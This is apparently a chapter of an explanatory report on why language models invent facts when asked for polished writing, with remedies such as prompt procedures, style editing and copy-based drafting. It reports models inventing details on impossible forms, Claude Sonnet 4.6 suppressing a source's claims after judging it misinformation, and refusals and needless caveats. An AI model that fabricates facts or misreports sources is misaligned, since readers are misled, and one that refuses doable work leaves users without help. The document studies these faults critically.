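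The method made some results worse. Disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Disagreement about lists rose because the reward models' scores had matched people's preferences fairly well before, and the method lowered the scores for lists too much.

Removing a bias can also remove a legitimate preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods for weakening the link between length and reward, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both methods lowered overall accuracy in predicting people's choices and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

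These methods train a reward model to score a style lower. To train it to score inventions lower, developers would need pairs of drafts written in the same style, with unsupported facts in only one. Both drafts of Pritchard's biography would be polished and equally long, but one would include a false degree where the other described her job using only what the note supports. Raters would also need to see the note, or they could prefer the draft with the degree and make the problem worse.

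The hardest cases are those in which a model can't honestly follow the requested format, such as when a form requires an education field but the note doesn't mention education. Training could include many of these cases and reward the model for leaving the field blank or explaining the problem, even though that violates the format. None of the training experiments described here tested this. Models from the same developer already handle such conflicts differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all of Usman's impossible forms about social-media posts, while Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in 90% of them.

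Such training would also need examples in which the note does give the degree. Otherwise the model might learn to leave education out whether or not it has the fact. Kang and colleagues' model similarly learned to say "I don't know" whether or not it knew the answer, after training on examples where that response was placed at random.

### Changing style inside a model

If style and factual accuracy were separate inside a model, developers could change one without touching the other. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tried this with eight styles, including happy, concise, verbose and poetic. They ran 10,000 instructions through a model with and without a system prompt that described the style, and averaged the difference between its internal states. This gave a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1. They then edited the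 model's output weights, W, to strengthen that direction:

W′ = W + αvvᵀW

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The edited model writes in the new style without an instruction in the prompt.

Most test scores fell by about a point or less. On MMLU, the broad exam that Hu and colleagues used to test personas, Llama 3 8B went from 69.24% to 68.75% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.12% to 69.44%. Scores fell further on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama went from 59.05% to 55.64% and Qwen from 60.17% to 56.81%. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes models slightly more willing to state unverified things confidently, but they didn't test that explanation. None of the eight styles was formal or authoritative.

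The directions may also capture more than style. For example, the system prompt for the verbose style asked for several examples of each point and for "extensive background information" even when the user had not requested it. An edit that reproduces the effect of that prompt would also lead the model to add content. To isolate style, the researchers would have to derive the directions from pairs of texts that make the same claims.

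The edit also did not clearly outperform a prompt. The paper describes the edit as much better at producing the requested style, but in its results for Llama 3, average adherence is 95%, compared with 99% for a system prompt. A judge also rated the quality of the edited model's answers lower, at 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.62.

Adding a direction while a model is running, instead of editing its weights, can be hard to control. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried this on three small models with 150 features, from emojis to the persona of a caring peer. If the direction was added too weakly, the feature didn't appear, and if it was added too strongly, the reply stopped answering the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates include many strengths that were bound to fail, so a well-chosen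 strength would succeed more often, but the right strength varied widely between features.

Researchers can also adjust a model's tendency to abstain without changing its style. Nguyen and colleagues tested an internal intervention at different strengths in ten models. The average rate of wrongly committing to an answer fell from about 30% at a strength of 1 to about 20% at a strength of 3. Qwen 4B's rate fell from 38% to 15%, but Gemma 4B's fell only from 43% to 41%. At a strength of 1,000, eight of the ten models were back near their original rates.

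## Keeping the requested register without inventing

People who write prompts can't retrain the model, but they can decide in advance what should happen when a fact is missing. The instruction "polished, authoritative leadership biography" leaves that decision to the model. This procedure settles it before the drafting starts:

1. List the facts that the draft may use, including any doubt about them.
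2. List what readers expect from the genre.
3. Compare the two lists and decide what to do about each gap.
4. Ask for a draft in the requested register, and give the model the facts and the decisions.
5. Split the draft into claims and compare each one with the list of facts.

The list of facts should be the only source in the prompt, because an attached document can supply extra claims, as it did in Saha and colleagues' peer-review experiment.

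A model can help with the second list by describing what leadership biographies usually cover, using the same knowledge of the genre that might otherwise lead it to invent a degree. The final comparison is probably safer in a new conversation containing only the facts and the draft, because models tend to repeat their own earlier confident statements.

### Five choices for a gap

Asking is the best choice when one person knows the answer and the draft depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample instruction to ask only when the missing information would make a real difference to the answer or carry a serious risk, and to keep each question narrow. Joan Pritchard will probably answer "Which region do you manage?" sooner than "Please tell us about your career." But asking doesn't work when software writes 300 biographies overnight and nobody is there to reply.

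Looking a fact up makes sense when a reliable record exists. The personnel file should settle whether Pritchard joined in 2016. Searching the web for a private person is riskier, since it could return another Joan Pritchard's degree. OpenAI recommends searching again when a required fact or date is missing, but not to support wording that could safely be more generic.

If nobody can confirm the year, the draft can give a less specific date. This trades detail for a better chance of being right. Suppose that a correct exact year is worth 2 points to readers, a correct vaguer date is worth less, and any false statement costs 3. With made-up probabilities, the average scores are:

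| Wording | Chance of being true | Points if true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "joined in 2016" | 80% | 2 | 1.00 |
| "joined in about 2016" | 97% | 1.8 | 1.66 |
| "joined before 2020" | 99.9% | 1 | 1.00 |

Here "in about 2016" is the best compromise. Kang and colleagues' model similarly gave less detail when it described an old puppet show only as short films featuring puppets. But a vaguer claim still needs some basis. "She has a degree" is less specific than "She has a master's degree in supply chain management", but Pritchard's note supports neither. Praise such as "respected" also needs a basis, because it adds a claim about other people's opinions.

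Leaving a topic out is fine when readers won't draw a false conclusion from its absence. A staff page that doesn't mention education implies nothing about whether Pritchard has a degree. But if a referral letter doesn't mention allergies, the next doctor may assume that the patient has none.

A placeholder works when the fact certainly exists and the document can't go out without it. "[start year to be confirmed]" is safe because Pritchard must have started in some year. But "[name of award]" implies that she won one, and whoever fills it in may feel obliged to find something.

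### Formal ways to state a gap

Formal writing doesn't have to be complete. Many formal genres have standard wording for missing or doubtful information, and each phrase makes a particular claim:

| Genre | Standard wording | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | "Smoking status not documented" | The record doesn't contain this information |
| Encyclopaedia entry | "Date of birth unknown" | Available sources don't establish the date |
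| Library catalogue | "n.d." | The publication carries no date |
| Museum label | "c. 1850" | The date is approximate |
| News report | "could not be independently verified" | Reporters tried to check and failed |
| Legal complaint | "on information and belief" | The party believes this but has no first-hand knowledge |

A prompt can specify the wording for missing information, as in "If the notes don't mention smoking, write 'Smoking status not documented'." That phrase sounds more clinical than an invented answer would, so the text keeps the requested register.

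A model can also misuse these phrases. "Could not be independently verified" is an invention if nobody tried to verify anything. If the allergy field in a patient's notes is empty, "Allergies not documented" is accurate, but "No known allergies" states a finding that isn't in the notes. In its advice on answering from sources, OpenAI warns that a lack of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no".

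A leadership biography has no such convention. "Her education is not documented" would be accurate but would read like a criticism of Pritchard, so leaving the topic out is better.

### Joan Pritchard's biography, reworked

Pritchard's note contains her name, her job and an uncertain year. The company could decide on the following plan:

| Expected item | In the note | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Name and job | Yes | Use them as they stand |
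| Start year | "2016, I think" | Look it up, and write "in about 2016" until then |
| Region | No, only "regional" | Ask Pritchard, and use a placeholder until she replies |
| Education | No | Leave it out |
| Honours | No | Leave them out |
| Results | No | Leave them out |

The original instruction was short:

> Turn this note into a polished, authoritative leadership biography.

The new one includes the decisions:

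> Write a formal, direct, third-person entry for the company's staff page. Two sentences are enough.
>
> Use only the facts below, and keep any doubt expressed in them. Copy any text in square brackets exactly. Do not mention education, honours or results, and do not describe her character, reputation or influence.
>
> Facts: Joan Pritchard is regional logistics manager for [region to be confirmed]. She joined the company in about 2016.

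A draft that follows it could read (this is again an invented illustration):

> Joan Pritchard is the company's regional logistics manager for [region to be confirmed]. She joined the company in about 2016.

"Staff page entry" replaces "leadership biography", a genre in which readers expect honours. "Formal, direct sentences" avoids the ambiguity of "authoritative". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly advises developers to describe the writing choices they want, because a label such as "friendly" can be ambiguous. "Two sentences are enough" removes the pressure to fill space that a 300-word limit might create.

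The final comparison is still necessary. Suppose the model writes this instead:

> Joan Pritchard leads the company's regional logistics operations, drawing on a decade of experience in the field.

This makes three claims the note doesn't support, even though it sounds like a restatement. "Leads" the operations may overstate her position, since she could be one of several managers. She may also have joined in another department, so the note doesn't support a decade of experience in logistics. And "a decade" removes the doubt about when she joined. These errors are much harder to notice than a false award, and someone reading only for tone would probably miss them.

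Once the personnel file confirms the year and Pritchard replies that she manages the northern region, the entry can become definite:

> Joan Pritchard is the company's regional logistics manager for the north. She joined the company in 2016.

This is formal and accurate but not impressive. For fuller entries, the company needs to collect more information. Its three-line form could also include optional questions about main responsibilities, education and one achievement. That would probably improve the biographies more than any further change to the prompt.

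### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide covers almost exactly this task, since it lists "leadership blurbs" among the texts that need special care. For editing, OpenAI recommends telling the model to preserve the requested document type, length, structure and genre before it improves the style, and to add no new claims, extra sections or promotional tone unless the user asks for them.

The advice for drafting is to separate sourced facts from creative wording. Dates, metrics and claims about products or customers should come from supplied or retrieved facts, with citations. The model shouldn't invent specifics to make a draft sound stronger. If it has few sourced facts, it should write a generic draft with placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions.

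The sample prompt needs some changes before it is used for biographies. It lists business claims, such as product capabilities and customer outcomes, but not degrees or awards, so those need to be added. Labelled assumptions are useful in a planning document, but a sentence like "We assume that she has a degree" can't go on a staff page. Preserving the genre doesn't help if the genre requires facts that nobody has.

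OpenAI's *Model guidance* repeats the drafting advice and describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly. That should help when a prompt is carefully worded, but it could also make a careless request for "education, awards and results" more likely to produce invented details.

When a prompt asks for a shorter answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide suggests telling the model to keep all required facts and caveats and to cut introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. An instruction like this could help keep the qualifier "I think" in Pritchard's note when someone asks for a tighter draft.

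The newer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, has no similar advice on placeholders or new claims. Its writing advice mainly covers formatting, plain language and stock phrases. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, which should help when facts are missing. But some developers find these questions disruptive, so OpenAI also provides sample prompts that make the model work more independently.

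Some of those prompts are meant for general work, and a company that copies them into a biography template could discourage the model from leaving a gap or pointing one out. One tells the model not to settle for a partial solution, and another tells it not to add "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" or approval steps because of hypothetical risks. The second prompt also tells the model to prepare a concrete result for review before it asks questions. That instruction fits the procedure better, because a draft with a marked gap is such a result.

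OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as using context to fill "routine gaps" and asking about gaps that could change the outcome. A missing degree could be either kind, so the prompt should specify which it is. The announcement also reports that the hallucination rate on an internal benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. That benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, so it doesn't show how often the model would invent an award.

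The closest thing to evidence about drafting in OpenAI's launch material is a customer's testimonial. Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey reports that Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions" in legal work and turns gaps into concrete drafting positions. This is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the quotation for a product launch, but it describes the behaviour needed for writing a biography.

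### How the Model Spec treats impossible requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a model that a developer has told to use only metric units. If a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the model should briefly explain that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers a flat refusal unhelpful and an answer in kilometres without explanation misleading.

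Someone may request a biography with an education section when the note doesn't mention education. The same reasoning suggests that the model can write the rest and add, outside the text for publication, "The note has no information on education." This avoids inventing a degree or refusing unnecessarily, and it tells the requester why the section is missing.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A request to "mention her national award" rests on an unsupported premise if the note doesn't mention one.

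These documents describe what OpenAI wants, and models may not always comply. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and doesn't claim its models follow it perfectly yet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well the models follow it.

The prompting guides give no test results for the advice on drafting, but the GPT-5.6 guide reports results for shorter system prompts. In a sample of internal tests on coding agents, they improved scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI therefore recommends stating each instruction once, then removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. Coding differs from writing biographies, but this method would show whether five versions of "do not invent" work better than one.

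### Telling a model to be faithful

An explicit instruction to stay faithful to a source usually helps, but it makes some models less faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on summaries of 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair followed the same template, but one made a claim that models tend to accept and the other made a conflicting claim, such as a mathematical error. A faithful summary reports the document's claim in both cases, and may add a separate disclaimer.

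The basic prompt asked for a one-sentence summary. The researchers then added an instruction to report only what the document states, to be strictly faithful, and not to add any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim is true. Faithfulness improved by a median of 8.8 percentage points across fifteen models, but the effect varied widely:

| Model | Change in overall faithfulness |
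|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +17.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.2 points |
| OLMo-3 32B (an intermediate training version) | +15.5 points |
| Tulu-3 8B | −5.2 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | −6.6 points |

With the instruction, five of the fifteen models became less faithful, and only five scored above 93%. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked with one model will be harmless in another.

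The instruction's ban on disclaimers plausibly explains Gemma's result. Without the instruction, Gemma often restated a doubtful claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which the researchers counted as faithful. With the instruction, its faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of documents about sensitive social topics.

A biography prompt that says "Return only the finished biography, with no comments" could cause the same problem, because it leaves the model nowhere to report a missing fact and might also discourage placeholders. A safer prompt would give the model a place for such remarks, like a line below the draft.

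The 17-point gains don't show how many invented awards the instruction would prevent. Zahraei and colleagues studied models that changed or suppressed claims in the source, which they distinguish from inventing claims the source lacks. Usman's test of an instruction not to infer sentiment is closer to the biography problem, and the instruction worked much better there in prose than on a form.

Asking a model to think first isn't a reliable remedy either. In another condition, Zahraei and colleagues told models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. For documents with conflicting claims, the share of faithful summaries fell from 69.6% to 54.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 66.7% to 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 65% of Claude's reasoning contained the argument that the source was misinformation and that its claim therefore shouldn't be reported.

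This result is a warning for the drafting procedure, which also starts by examining the source. But the procedure produces a list that a person can correct before the model writes anything, whereas the models in the experiment went straight from reasoning to the summary. A note about a logistics manager also contains much less for a model to contradict than a document with false claims.

### Drafting by copying

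Another approach is to have the model reuse the source's own words. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, first examined answers from six models to 839 questions about supplied passages. Models that copied more of the passage tended to invent less. The researchers then tested prompts that encourage copying:

- With strict copying, the model selects relevant sentences from the source and only changes their order.
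- With linked copying, it may also add short transitions between the copied passages.
- With a writer and a reviewer, one prompt drafts an answer and another criticises its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The writer revises until a measure of copying passes a threshold.

The table compares strict copying and the writer-and-reviewer method with the more faithful of two standard prompts. The first figure is a faithfulness score out of 100, averaged over two automatic checkers and three sets of questions. The figure in parentheses is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

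| Model | Standard prompt | Strict copying | Writer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 (26.8) | 87.7 (47.3) | 87.3 (21.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4 (25.2) | 91.4 (29.2) | 88.7 (21.1) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.6 (25.4) | 91.7 (34.7) | 90.5 (22.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6 (31.3) | 91.0 (40.3) | 88.9 (26.1) |

Strict copying was the most faithful of these methods but produced the least fluent text. The writer-and-reviewer method kept most of the gain in faithfulness and was also more fluent than the standard prompt, which is the most encouraging result for someone who wants polished text.

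Long and colleagues meant the transitions in linked copying only to connect the copied passages, not to add facts. But for three of the four models, linked copying scored about 5 to 10 points lower on faithfulness than strict copying. Phrases such as "as a result" can turn two accurate sentences into an unsupported claim about cause and effect. In Pritchard's biography, "Since joining in 2016, she has risen to regional logistics manager" would turn two facts from the note into a claim that she was promoted.

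Long and colleagues measured copying in two ways. If *A* is the answer, |*A*| its length, and each *f* a copied fragment of length |*f*|, then:

coverage = Σ|f| / |A|

density = Σ|f|² / |A|

Coverage is the share of the answer's words that the model copied. Density gives more weight to long fragments by squaring the length of each one before dividing by the answer's word count. "Joan Pritchard is the company's regional logistics manager" has eight words. Five of them come from the note, in the fragments "Joan Pritchard" and "regional logistics manager", so coverage is 5/8, or about 0.63, and density is (2² + 3²)/8, or about 1.63.

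"Joan Pritchard, regional logistics manager, won an award" also has eight words and the same two fragments, so it gets the same scores. Measuring copying therefore can't replace comparing claims. The reviewer in this method checks faithfulness as well as copying, but it is also a language model and could miss the invented award.

The experiment is also limited because it tested answers to questions, not requests for a particular register, and because automatic checkers may favour text that repeats the source's wording. Asking a model to copy doesn't guarantee that it will. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a document's main conclusion in the document's own words, Claude Sonnet's faithfulness was 45.4 points lower for conflicting claims than for accepted ones, the largest gap in their study.

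In a biography, copying works best for job titles, dates, qualifications and the names of organisations, since small changes to these can alter the facts. The writer can reword the rest more freely. But Pritchard's note contains so little to copy that a longer biography would still need more facts.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious drawback is blandness. Pritchard's new entry has two sentences, while a colleague who supplied a full CV may have eight. Readers could conclude that Pritchard is less accomplished, though the difference may only reflect who wrote the notes. The company can reduce this unfairness by asking everyone the same questions or by giving every manager a short entry with the same few items.

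Placeholders can also end up in published documents. If 300 biographies contain two placeholders each and a proofreader catches 98% of them, 12 will reach the website. If every placeholder uses the same fixed mark, such as double square brackets, software can find them all and block publication until someone resolves them. It will miss placeholders that a model words in its own way, such as "TBC" or "a leading university". The second is worse because readers will take it as fact.

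Blocking publication can itself push people to invent facts. An employee who needs to publish a page by five o'clock may type a plausible year just to clear the warning. The software should also offer to delete the sentence or make it less specific.

A strict instruction may lead a model to refuse a task it could have done with the available facts. OpenAI also treats unnecessary caution as a defect, and in March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Adding a sentence such as "Two sentences are enough" to the instruction should make refusal less likely, because it tells the model that a short draft is acceptable.

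When a model fills in a form, developers need to change the software as well as the prompt. A publishing system may accept only a number as the year of joining, so "about 2016" would cause an error and "2016" would hide the uncertainty. A separate field for whether the year is confirmed would solve this. The education field can be optional, so that the page leaves the topic out when the field is empty. Developers should then test the form with incomplete notes, because several of the models in Usman's experiment kept inventing answers even when the form let them report missing information.
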